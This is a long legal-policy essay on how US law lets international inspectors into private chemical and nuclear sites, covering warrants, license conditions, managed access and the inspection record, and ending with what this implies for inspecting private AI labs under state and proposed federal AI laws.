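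The notice must include "all appropriate evidence or reasons" from the requesting state, so Pell Harbor may also learn what that state knows while the company still controls the warehouse. The word "appropriate" gives officials some room to protect a source. They can also draft the warrant application in advance and choose when to send the notice. But they must send it before they can seek the warrant, so delaying it leaves the judge less time.

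### What inspectors may see and take

In a voluntary inspection without a facility agreement, inspectors may examine anything on the premises that is relevant to compliance. The U.S. Code excludes several kinds of information "unless required by the Convention": finances, prices, sales and marketing other than shipments, personnel, research, patents, and data kept for environmental or workplace safety rules. If Pell Harbor were working on a new catalyst, it could normally withhold its laboratory notebooks. If inspectors found traces of a Schedule 1 chemical and needed the notebooks to explain them, the government could argue that the Convention required access.

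The act also exempts companies from reporting a substance, or accepting a routine inspection to verify it, if it contains less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical.

The government can require a company to provide samples, but the company decides who takes them. No sample may leave the United States for analysis, in keeping with Condition 18, so inspectors who doubt an American laboratory's result cannot have the sample retested abroad.

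An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA may not join the team, presumably so that companies can consent to a treaty inspection without worrying that it will lead to a fine for pollution. The President may object to individual inspectors, for instance because they threaten the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review the objection.

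Under section 6727 of the U.S. Code, the President may refuse a request to inspect any facility if the inspection may threaten national security. The nuclear agreement has a comparable exclusion, but the IAEA agreed to it. Section 6727 is only American law, so it cannot change the United States' obligations to other countries. A President who used it to block an inspection required by the Convention could put the country in breach of the Convention without breaking any domestic law.

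Congress gave companies that lose secrets a generous remedy. If Pell Harbor believes that an inspector passed its catalyst design to a competitor, it can sue the United States for taking its property. It must first give a year's notice, during which the State Department seeks redress through diplomacy. It must then make a prima facie case, which means presenting enough evidence to win if the government does not respond. If it does, the government must disprove the claim and cannot rely on sovereign immunity, the rule that usually protects it from lawsuits. The court considers, among other things, whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. This remedy is close to what Rotunda had asked for, but nuclear companies have nothing similar under Part 75.

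The government then tries to recover its money. It can sue the inspector's home country if the inspector was acting on that country's behalf. It must also impose sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector and on any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. The sanctions include a ban on loans from American banks, and the government may suspend them if it receives full compensation. People responsible for a leak can lose the right to enter the United States, and so can their spouses and minor children.

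### Whether these limits weaken the treaty

Hersey and Ventura thought that the Convention's effectiveness depended on challenge inspections, but they doubted that the government could get warrants for most of them. They were writing about an early version of the bill, but the final act did not remove the difficulty. Innocent owners have good reason to consent and clear their names, so the warrant requirement matters most when an owner has something to hide. To get a warrant in such a case, the government may need the same evidence that the inspectors hope to find.

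The limits may also do harm abroad if other countries copy the rule on samples or the President's power to turn inspectors away, as the NRC had feared they would copy Exxon's proposal for disputed inspections. The Senate seems to have wanted stronger inspections elsewhere than it would accept at home. Under Condition 13, the President must seek an urgent challenge inspection if there is persuasive information that another member's violation threatens American security.

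Supporters of the conditions replied that the United States might not have joined the Convention without them. One senator said in the Congressional Record that he intended to vote for it only as long as its strong conditions stayed in the resolution. He was mainly worried about cheating by other countries and the protection of American troops, so his speech does not show that the warrants in particular won votes. But the resolution passed with only seven votes more than the two-thirds it needed, so the negotiators had reason to be careful.

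The warrant requirement also has a legal defense. The Convention allows for constitutional obligations on searches, and a system without warrants could have collapsed if a court had struck it down. The U.S. Congress took that possibility seriously enough to let anyone subject to a search challenge the act's constitutionality, and it gave such cases priority in the courts through the end of 2000. For routine inspections this defense is convincing, because a warrant is a small burden and protects the inspection from a later challenge.

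The Fourth Amendment does not justify all the limits on inspections. It does not require samples to stay in the country, although the Senate made that a condition of ratification. Neither the Constitution nor the Senate's 28 conditions required that the President have the power to refuse an inspection. Congress enacted that power in October 1998, when the United States had been a member of the Convention for almost 18 months.

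## 2004 to 2009: licenses and warrants under one nuclear protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program, some of it close to plants the IAEA was inspecting. The inspectors had been checking the nuclear material Iraq declared, so they learned little about what it had left out. In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model agreement that gave inspectors more information and wider access. The United States signed its own version, the Additional Protocol, on June 12, 1998.

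The United States did not have to sign, and its motive was much the same as in 1967. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), many countries without nuclear weapons had urged the United States to accept the new terms, and its signature helped persuade them to accept them too. The committee expected the IAEA to discover little in a country that openly has nuclear weapons. The committee approved the Protocol by 19 votes to 0, and the full Senate consented on March 31, 2004.

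The American version adds a national security exclusion to the model text. Linton Brooks, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, told the committee that the government could invoke it without giving the IAEA a reason. But he said it was not "a national inconvenience exemption", so it would not exempt a company from an inspection that was merely inconvenient.

### Places without a license

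The original safeguards agreement covers nuclear material, but the Protocol also covers activities that could help a weapons program even where no uranium or plutonium is present. The United States must tell the IAEA about uranium mines, factories that make certain nuclear equipment, and research on steps such as enriching uranium. At a plant that the IAEA has selected for safeguards, inspectors can ask to see any building on the site. Access under the Protocol is called complementary access.

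The Protocol forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so there are no routine inspections. The IAEA can choose which mines and selected sites to visit to check for undeclared activity. It can visit a factory or an off-site laboratory only if there is a question about the American declaration or an inconsistency in it.

Many of these places have no NRC license. Suppose Tarn Creek Fuel buys the zirconium tubes for its fuel rods from Orrin Tube, another invented company. Orrin has to report its location and annual production because its tubes go into reactors. But it never handles uranium, so it needs no license and Part 75 does not apply to it.

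Congress covered such companies in the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006, which it passed as part of *United States and India Nuclear Cooperation* (2006). In February 2008 President George W. Bush told several agencies, including the Commerce Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to write regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008) came out on October 31 and cover commercial activities that neither the NRC nor an Agreement State regulates. In December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2008) issued a rule for companies licensed by the NRC or an Agreement State. The Protocol entered into force in 2009.

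The result is a system with three different routes into private sites:

| Place | Agency | Usual notice from the IAEA | What lets inspectors in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on a selected plant's site, during another inspection there | NRC | Two hours, or less in exceptional cases | License duty; the 2006 act requires neither consent nor a warrant if entry is constitutional |
| Other places run by licensees | NRC | 24 hours | License duty, though the act's consent rule may also apply |
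| Commercial sites outside NRC control | Commerce | 24 hours | Consent or an administrative warrant |

Hard-rock uranium mines report to Commerce, while mines that dissolve the uranium underground and pump it to the surface report to the NRC. Commerce estimated that 119 locations, plus the sites of 10 selected plants, would have to report to one agency or the other.

The NRC amended 13 parts of its regulations to apply the new duty to its licensees. It even added the duty to the terms of licenses for byproduct material, which includes radioactive material made in reactors. The rule covers a licensee's nuclear-related manufacturing and research as well as its material. A company that makes shielded cells for handling radioactive material may therefore have to admit inspectors to its workshop, even if it has a license only for the material it uses to test the cells. A competitor without a license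 could refuse to admit inspectors until there was a warrant.

Companies had much less say than in 1979. The NRC took no public comments because, it said, the rule concerned foreign affairs and codified obligations the agency could not change. Commerce asked for comments and received them from one respondent, who worried about how inspectors would treat confidential information. Its Bureau of Industry and Security answered most of the points but noted that the respondent's site came under the NRC, and suggested asking the NRC about it.

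### Consent or a warrant at Orrin Tube

Suppose Orrin reports making 40,000 tubes a year, but import records from other countries suggest that it shipped 60,000. The IAEA normally has to ask the US government about the discrepancy before requesting access. The Commerce Department passes the question to Orrin, which has 15 days to answer. If its answer doesn't explain the extra tubes, the IAEA may ask to visit.

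Each visit requires the US government's authorization. Under section 8122 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the government must also send Orrin a separate written notice for each visit, as soon as possible after hearing from the IAEA. The notice is similar in content to the one for a chemical inspection.

Like a chemical company, Orrin may refuse without giving a reason. The current Commerce rules, in eCFR's *Complementary Access* (2008), give it the same four hours to decide. If the IAEA gives the minimum notice at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and Commerce passes it on at once, Orrin has until 1 p.m. If it refuses then, Commerce has 20 hours to get a warrant before the inspectors are due, and the court will be closed for most of that time.

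Section 8123 of the U.S. Code requires an affidavit that:

- states that the Protocol is in force and that Orrin's factory is subject to complementary access;
- states that the request and its purpose are in line with Article 4 of the Protocol, on when the IAEA may seek access;
- gives assurances that inspectors will stay within Article 6, on what they may do and collect;
- lists the items, documents and areas they want to search or seize;
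- gives the earliest start, the expected length and the times of day;
- states that the government has one of two acceptable grounds for choosing the location.

The first ground is probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that a required report is incorrect or incomplete and that the location contains evidence of this. The second is a reasonable general plan based on specific neutral criteria. The Supreme Court described essentially the same two grounds for an administrative warrant in *Barlow's*. As with a routine chemical inspection, the judge normally does not hear from the company and must promptly issue the warrant if the affidavit is complete.

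The first ground makes this procedure easier for the government than the one for challenge inspections at chemical plants, where its suspicion must be strong enough to justify a criminal search warrant. The government needs evidence only of a faulty report, not of a weapons program. In the case of Orrin's factory, the import records would probably be enough evidence.

If the IAEA merely found Orrin's description of its work hard to follow, that might not amount to probable cause. The neutral plan would not help much either, because the IAEA would have picked Orrin in response to a question about that firm. Under the Protocol, if the United States cannot provide access to a factory or an off-site laboratory, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means. Commerce might, for instance, ask a neighboring business to let inspectors in.

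The Protocol has no such alternative for mines, so a judge who refused a warrant to inspect one could put the United States in breach. But the IAEA visits mines selectively and does not need a question about a particular mine to visit it, so the government should find it easier to show that the mine was chosen under a neutral plan.

Once a judge has issued the warrant, a willful refusal would expose Orrin to the same civil penalties as under the 1998 act.

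### What inspectors may learn about research

Section 8122 excludes much the same kinds of information from inspection as the 1998 act. Inspectors therefore may not see research data "unless required by the Additional Protocol", even though the Protocol was partly meant to open up research.

A company has to declare only a general description of its research and where it takes place. Inspectors can often check this by looking at the equipment, without reading laboratory notebooks. Commerce's rules let them see research data that the company has reported on two forms. They can see other research data only if the leader of the US team, after hearing from the company, decides that access is both appropriate and necessary for the purpose of the visit.

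### Two hours' notice at Tarn Creek

Under the Protocol, inspectors on a routine visit to Tarn Creek can ask to see the research laboratory, although it is not one of their strategic points. They need to give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, which leaves the company little time to move or hide anything.

The government could not realistically get a warrant in two hours. The 2006 act therefore allows entry without consent or a warrant when the Protocol requires notice of two hours or less, but only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". Congress left the courts to decide when such an entry is lawful. The exception applies only at sites where the IAEA is already inspecting or verifying design information, and the private plants among them are generally licensed.

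As with other inspections under Part 75, the government would have a good case for entering most of Tarn Creek's buildings without a warrant, but a weaker case for a building that has never held uranium. If a court ruled against the government there, it would need consent or a warrant, and the two hours would probably run out before it got either.

### Can a licensee refuse?

Suppose Tarn Creek also has a research laboratory in another town, and the IAEA asks to visit it on 24 hours' notice. Under section 75.8, the company "shall allow" complementary access that the NRC has approved, but under section 8123 of the U.S. Code, the owner of a location may refuse consent. The act defines a location as any place that the United States declares or the IAEA specifies, with no exception for licensees.

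The NRC could argue that its power over licensees comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress left in place in 2006. It based the 2008 rule on that older law, not on the new act. It could also argue that the new act requires officials to "seek or have" the owner's consent, and that a company that accepts a license has in a sense already consented. Bush's executive order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, slightly supports this reading. It authorizes Commerce to obtain warrants for places it regulates but does not mention warrants for the NRC, perhaps because nobody expected the NRC to need them.

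Tarn Creek could reply that a regulation cannot take away a right Congress has given. The act requires every instance of complementary access to follow its procedures, and its only exception to the consent rule is for short notice. Congress also knew that licensees would be affected, since it listed the NRC among the agencies that might carry out the act. And a right to refuse for no reason would mean little if the company could lose its license for using it.

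The act, the executive order and the regulations do not settle the matter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission mentions the act in its explanation of the rule but does not discuss consent or warrants. Tarn Creek seems to have the better argument from the wording. A court could reconcile the two texts by requiring a warrant when a licensee refuses, and treating the license duty as binding once the government has the warrant. But a company that depends on the commission for its license has little reason to contest a single visit.

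The act's access provisions have no equivalent of section 6712, which bars the government from demanding waivers of constitutional rights in chemical cases. Tarn Creek would therefore have to rely on the right to withhold consent or on the Constitution.

### Managed access and escorts

Managed access means protecting secrets while still letting inspectors do what they came for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists six measures:

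- removing sensitive papers from offices;
- covering sensitive displays, stores and equipment;
- covering sensitive pieces of equipment such as computers or electronic systems;
- logging off computers and turning off devices that show data;
- limiting instruments and environmental samples to the purpose of the visit;
- in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain parts of the location.

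The list comes from an arrangement that the United States and the IAEA signed along with the Protocol, mainly to protect national security. Every country with an Additional Protocol may also manage inspectors' access to protect trade secrets, safety and information that could help someone build a weapon. The measures for these purposes depend on the site.

Licensees must tell the NRC in advance what they need to protect, and selected plants must have a managed access or security plan at all times. Orrin needs no plan, but it identifies its own confidential information and works out with Commerce how to protect it when a visit comes up. If Orrin covers the machine that shapes its tubes, the inspectors may be unable to judge how many tubes it can make. Commerce's team must then make every reasonable effort to find another way for them to judge this, such as showing them production and shipping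 records.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated, in an analysis printed with the committee's report, that the Protocol would cost federal agencies $20 million to $30 million to set up and $10 million to $15 million a year after that. Most of the money would go toward protecting national security and companies' secrets. The IAEA's extra inspections in the United States would cost about $240,000 a year.

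Part 75 requires a constant escort for inspectors at licensed sites, and section 8162 of the U.S. Code requires one for every inspection under the Protocol. At places like Orrin, a Commerce team provides the escort. Its leader decides whether each request is consistent with the Protocol, and inspectors may not take away a document, photograph or sample without the team's consent.

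## What inspections in practice have shown, 1981 to 2026

IAEA inspectors have visited American sites more than 800 times since the safeguards agreement took effect, but probably only a minority of those visits were to plants that private companies run under NRC licenses. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, by White-Horton and Lane, gives the fullest published figures. White-Horton worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which maintains the government's database of the inspections, and Lane at the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry trade association.

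One estimate puts the total at between 700 and 1,000 inspections by about 2017. The low end can't be right if the same source's other figures are correct, because it counts 209 inspections from 1981 to 1990 and over 600 at Energy Department facilities since 1994, which makes more than 800.

### Nuclear plants

Part 75 seems to have been used mostly in the 1980s. The 209 inspections of that decade took place at 14 sites: six nuclear power stations, six fuel fabrication plants, a storage site and a gas centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. That averages about three inspections per site every two years, though the IAEA may not have inspected all 14 for the whole decade.

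The IAEA had long used American plants partly for practice. In 1962, well before the safeguards agreement, it inspected three research reactors and a power reactor to test its procedures on plants of different designs.

The purpose of the inspections changed in 1994, when the Energy Department began to open storage sites for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the United States no longer needed for defense. Inspectors went to vaults at Hanford in Washington State, Rocky Flats in Colorado and the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. They also went to a plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, where the company BWXT diluted 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium. The dilution project ended in June 2006, and the government took the plant off the Eligible Facilities List. Rocky Flats closed, and inspections stopped at Hanford in 2007 and at Y-12 in 2009.

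The plutonium from Rocky Flats and Hanford went to the K-Area vault at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In December 2020 that vault was the only place in the country under IAEA inspection, according to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*.

The 600 or more visits since 1994 are weak evidence about license conditions, because the government was mostly admitting inspectors to its own property. The Lynchburg plant is probably an exception. White-Horton and Lane seem to count it among their five Energy Department facilities, but a private company owned it, and the NRC lists two projects of this kind among the licensed plants that the IAEA has inspected.

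Two NRC web pages, both last reviewed on the same day in December 2020, give slightly different counts of the licensed plants inspected. One gives 12 since 1980. The other gives 13 between 1980 and 2005: six power reactors, five plants making low-enriched fuel and the two dilution projects. By either count, the IAEA has inspected about one in twenty of the more than 250 licensed plants it could have chosen.

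According to the NRC, the IAEA has selected no licensed plant for inspection since 2010, but White-Horton and Lane record two inspections at Urenco USA, an enrichment plant in Eunice, New Mexico, in 2014 and 2015. The most likely explanation is that the IAEA selected Urenco under the lighter protocol and that the inspectors came only to verify its design information. The NRC would not count such visits as selection for inspection.

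In fiscal year 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the IAEA declarations under the Additional Protocol with 298 changes and new activities, along with reports on 261 exports of nuclear equipment and material. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* gives these figures but does not mention any visits by inspectors under the Protocol. The previous year's report doesn't mention any either, and neither report records a company requiring Commerce to get a warrant.

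### The plants that send reports

In 2020, four licensed plants were selected for reporting only. Three make reactor fuel: Framatome's in Richland, Washington, Westinghouse's in Columbia, South Carolina, and Global Nuclear Fuel's in Wilmington, North Carolina. The fourth is Urenco USA. The Columbia and Wilmington sites came up in the argument over the 1979 draft of Part 75.

The NRC says that reports from these plants help the IAEA follow nuclear material into other countries. For instance, if Columbia reports shipping fuel to a foreign reactor, the IAEA can compare that report with what the reactor's operator reports receiving. For this, the IAEA needs the American plant's figures much more than it needs to inspect the plant.

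Indirect evidence suggests that the list had not grown by the end of 2025. That December the NRC published a new estimate of the burden of Part 75, which PolicyRisk's *US-IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Paper Trail Extended* (2025) summarizes as ten respondents and 3,234 hours of work a year. About six of the entities covered are in Puerto Rico and other Caribbean territories, which have their own safeguards agreement. The four reporting plants bring the total to about ten, so the estimate does not appear to include a newly selected plant.

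The estimate averages about 323 hours per respondent, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. That average is probably misleading, because a fuel plant has to account for a constant flow of uranium, while a Caribbean respondent may own little more than some depleted uranium shielding.

For comparison, the Commerce Department estimates that the chemical rules take 725 respondents 15,815 hours a year, or about 22 hours each, according to PolicyRisk. The nuclear rules require far more work from each company but apply to very few. Both estimates concern paperwork, so they don't show which kind of inspection costs a company more.

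### Chemical plants

The record of chemical inspections is thinner in some ways but more useful, because nearly all of it concerns private companies. According to BIS (2008), OPCW inspectors first visited an American industrial plant in May 2000 and made about one visit a month after that. BIS held a ceremony in November 2008 to mark the hundredth inspection.

International inspections of American chemical plants started late, three years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. IAEA inspections of American nuclear plants began in 1981, within about a year of the safeguards agreement taking effect, because the NRC had its rule ready. This faster start is the clearest practical advantage of the license method in the American record, though it depended on a licensing system that chemical plants never had.

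The pace later changed little. BIS's *FY 2022 Annual Report* records 10 inspections of chemical plants that year, when visits resumed after a break for Covid, and there were 14 the next year. Both figures are well below the annual cap of 20, which applies only to some types of plant. The OPCW was behind schedule worldwide in fiscal 2022, having completed 71 percent of its 241 budgeted inspections in the first three quarters.

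A more recent number is hard to find. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* is mostly about export controls and gives no count of chemical inspections.

Companies deal with the Convention mainly on paper. In fiscal 2023 BIS sent the OPCW 617 declarations and reports from American plants and trading companies, or 44 for every inspection. (Many of those came from traders or small producers that the OPCW could not have inspected.)

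BIS also gathers data for a yearly State Department report on what inspections cost companies and the government. Its own annual reports do not give the cost or length of the visits. Readers of those reports can therefore judge the length only from the legal limits, which are 24 hours for most plants and 96 hours for those with Schedule 2 chemicals.

BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* gives a fair idea of what companies and inspectors disagree about. Much of the document concerns where a plant ends. Inspectors may check the whole "declared plant site", but a chemical complex can contain several businesses behind one fence. The company has to show with official documents which parts it controls. BIS advises companies to give the declared area its own name so that inspectors don't arrive expecting to see the entire complex.

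Another recurring problem is that ordinary American safety and security measures can look suspicious. Inspectors want to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, and signs of secret production include armed guards, motion detectors, decontamination equipment, emergency shelters and blast-resistant control rooms. Many American plants have some of these for legitimate reasons, often because regulations require them, and the company has to explain them. BIS suggests doing so on an introductory car tour, along a route it plans with the company beforehand to avoid sensitive areas.

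At Schedule 2 plants, inspectors also check the records for the current year and the previous three. The arithmetic is much like Tarn Creek's, and the company has to explain any gap, perhaps as waste or residue left in drums. Inspectors then ask for individual batch records to test the totals. At plants with less dangerous chemicals, spot checks of production logs or utility bills are usually enough.

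None of these BIS documents mentions a warrant application or a company that refused entry, and there seems to be no public record of either. BIS reported in 2008 that the first hundred inspections had led to "no reported loss" of confidential business information. That is reassuring, but BIS was responsible for protecting the information and made the statement at a ceremony to celebrate the program. A company may also never learn that an inspector passed on a secret.

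### No challenge inspection anywhere

Challenge inspections caused the most trouble in the constitutional debate, but the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member state requested one between 1997 and July 2025. An American judge has therefore never had to decide whether a foreign government's suspicions amount to probable cause. Hersey and Ventura may well have been right that most applications would fail, but their prediction is untested.

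Member states have instead asked the OPCW for other help. It has sent missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany, the United Kingdom and other countries in response to the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals as weapons. The OPCW describes these as ad hoc operations that fit current threats better than the procedures of the 1990s. These missions are a poor substitute for a surprise visit to a private factory because most respond to an attack or a threat rather than a suspicion about what a company is making.

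The OPCW keeps training for a challenge. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practiced such scenarios in Slovakia with real chemical warfare agents. Some of the remaining obstacles are mundane, and they come from governments:

- 20 of the 193 member states had given no usable information about visas for inspectors;
- 51 had not designated a point of entry for inspection teams;
- 107 had provided no information on the radio frequencies a team could use.

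The point of entry matters because the 108-hour deadline for access starts when the team arrives there. A government that had never named a point of entry could delay an inspection before any plant owner could refuse it. The state may be the main obstacle in many countries, although debates about warrants can make the owner seem to be.

### Why refusals are so hard to find

Even if no company has refused an inspection, the underlying refusal rate could still be a few percent. Suppose none of the first hundred chemical inspections was refused. If each company had a 3 percent chance of refusing, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of a hundred acceptances in a row (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The record would therefore be strong evidence against a refusal rate much above 3 percent, but it would not rule out a rate of one in fifty. This calculation assumes the inspections are independent, which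 they are not if some companies were inspected several times.

The public might also not hear about a refusal. The government applies for warrants without the company present, and neither side has much reason to publicize the dispute. The inspected site writes a report on each inspection for the nuclear database at Oak Ridge, but only about 20 people had access to that database in 2017. The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, written around 2004, observed that the local press no longer mentioned foreign inspectors at American facilities, even in passing.

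Some disagreements probably never become refusals. The NRC tells licensees to call at once if they cannot accommodate an inspection on the planned date, so a plant manager who doesn't want visitors during a difficult week can ask for another date without breaking a federal rule. The government can also keep a sensitive process out of inspectors' view, as long as the company makes a reasonable effort to provide the data in another way. At chemical plants, the planned tour route and the help BIS offers before a visit can also keep disagreements from becoming refusals. These arrangements make inspections easier to accept, but they also mean that a count of refusals would miss most of the resistance.

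The lack of reported refusals is better evidence of willingness among chemical companies than among nuclear ones. A nuclear licensee could lose its license for turning inspectors away, so it's unclear whether one that admits them is willing or afraid. Chemical companies can refuse without penalty. If they still let inspectors in about once a month for years, most of them were probably content to do so, as the Justice Department predicted in 1996.

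Deterrence may still explain part of this record. A company gains very little by refusing a routine inspection, because a warrant is almost certain to follow and the refusal draws attention. Companies may therefore consent because they know the government could get a warrant, even if it never requests one. In that case, the record would look exactly the same as if they were simply cooperative.

The IAEA has also hardly tested the rule at private nuclear plants recently. The license condition would have let inspectors in if the IAEA had chosen to send them, so the lack of testing isn't a failure of the condition.

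The biggest gap in both records is that they provide almost no evidence of whether either method would work against a company determined to hide a violation. Even a perfect record of routine inspections would do little to fill this gap, because those inspections go to sites that owners have declared, with chemicals or uranium they have reported. Only a challenge inspection could reach a place like Pell Harbor's rented warehouse, and there has never been one.

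### Where every operator is subject to inspection

States without nuclear weapons would provide a better test of license conditions. The NPT does not let them choose which plants to offer for inspection, so the IAEA returns to their plants year after year, and the operators expect it to.

A small part of the United States is already in this position. A separate treaty bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, and the US agreement with the IAEA under that treaty covers Puerto Rico, the US Virgin Islands and the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, among other places. The agreement dates from 1989, but a protocol suspended nearly all its reporting and inspection duties. After the IAEA asked countries to give up such protocols in their original form, the NRC (2018) extended Part 75 to everyone in these territories who possesses uranium, plutonium or thorium covered by the rules.

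Holders of material in the territories must report each year what they have and admit inspectors, even if the material is only shielding in a piece of equipment. The IAEA doesn't have to select them from a list first. The NRC noted that the agreement resembles one for a country without nuclear weapons, but it expected inspections to be infrequent, so they will probably not provide much evidence.

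Canada is a better comparison because private companies such as Bruce Power and Cameco run some of its largest nuclear sites. Its General Nuclear Safety and Control Regulations require every licensee to take all necessary measures to facilitate Canada's compliance with any applicable safeguards agreement. This duty is much broader than the itemized one in Part 75. A Canadian operator would find it harder to argue that a request fell outside its obligations, but the general rule also leaves it less certain about what inspectors can ask for. The national regulator can add detail through the license.

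Under its Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act 1987, Australia requires a permit to possess nuclear material and attaches conditions to the permit. But the country's only operating reactor, at Lucas Heights near Sydney, belongs to a government agency, so even a long run of smooth inspections there would show little about how private firms respond to permit conditions.

The laws of both countries impose a duty on operators, but they do not show how many inspections took place or whether any operator refused one. A fair comparison with the United States would need both facts.

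The United Kingdom is of limited use as a comparison because it is also a nuclear-weapon state with a voluntary agreement. In 2019 the IAEA had three British sites on its list, an enrichment plant and two stores, against one store in the United States, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website that draws on the IAEA's annual report. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it conducts in nuclear-weapon states, so its reports can't be used to compare how often British and American operators are inspected. One legal difference is that Parliament gave IAEA inspectors rights of access under the country's Additional Protocol in a statute, the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000, so access does not depend on the terms of an operator's license.

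Australia's chemical plants may be the most instructive case because they are largely private and the law uses both American methods, permits and judicial warrants. A permit condition on access would give a company a reason to admit inspectors. If the company refused anyway, or had never applied for a permit, the authorities could still seek a warrant from a judge. Section 6712 might prevent a similar permit in the United States, but nothing in the American record suggests that the two methods could not work together.

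## Which method would reach inside a private AI lab

As of December 2026, international inspectors have no legal right to enter an American AI lab. Krawec (2026) notes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that no international body regulates AI. The United States has no general license for running an AI lab, and no American law appears to require a lab to admit foreign inspectors.

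### The law in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to report serious incidents to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The laws mostly require disclosure, and none seems to create an operating license like the NRC's or give foreign inspectors a right of entry.

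New York's law comes closest to a license. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and made a required payment. It must renew the statement every two years. This looks more like a registration than a license, because the company must file and pay but need not persuade an official that it is fit to operate.

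Illinois will require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in the country. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but the audits start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act also covers access, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The auditor would presumably enter under a contract with the developer, as in a financial audit, but the law would require the developer to hire an auditor. Congress could similarly require labs to sign contracts with international inspectors.

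The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House version of the bill has no such provision and that the two chambers have until January 5 to agree.

At the federal level, outsiders get access by agreement. The Next Web reports that developers let a federal center test their models under voluntary commitments, that they can withdraw at any time, and that no statute requires testing before release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House's own system for vetting models is also voluntary and that the government does not plan to publish it.

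Under a separate voluntary accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent computing power to many other companies, are not among the six.

By mid-September no AI bill had reached the floor of the House, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Stronger proposals have followed, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three:

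- The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is a license, but for a model's release, not for a laboratory or data center.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.
- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to check developers. In the July version, the Commerce Department licenses these organizations, not the labs, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

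The SAFE AI Act would probably be the easiest to adapt for international inspectors, because American officials would already be in the building and could escort them, as NRC staff escort IAEA inspectors.

### What inspection proposals leave to national law

The simplest inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as "currently deployable" and lists the labor required as the main limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access. They assume strong political will and heavy state involvement in AI projects. They focus on agreements between countries and leave closer study of domestic regulation to future work.

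Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used an organization's inspectors in 47 percent of cases. For AI, they propose a new organization modeled on the OPCW that would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with visits as a backup. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. They leave the details of access to later work and do not discuss national law.

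Krawec went through 24 IAEA methods and looked for an AI equivalent of each. One method is the inventory report that Tarn Creek submits, and its AI equivalent would be an itemized list of a data center's hardware, including chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no central body has the power to make developers report. But the IAEA has no such power over Tarn Creek either and relies on the NRC to compel the report. An American regulator could therefore collect hardware lists before an international body existed.

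The most detailed proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. The writers offer the draft as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law. The treaty would ban large training runs and create an International Superintelligence Agency. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. For training runs somewhat below the banned size, states would give the agency the training code, supervised access to the data and, on request, copies of the model.

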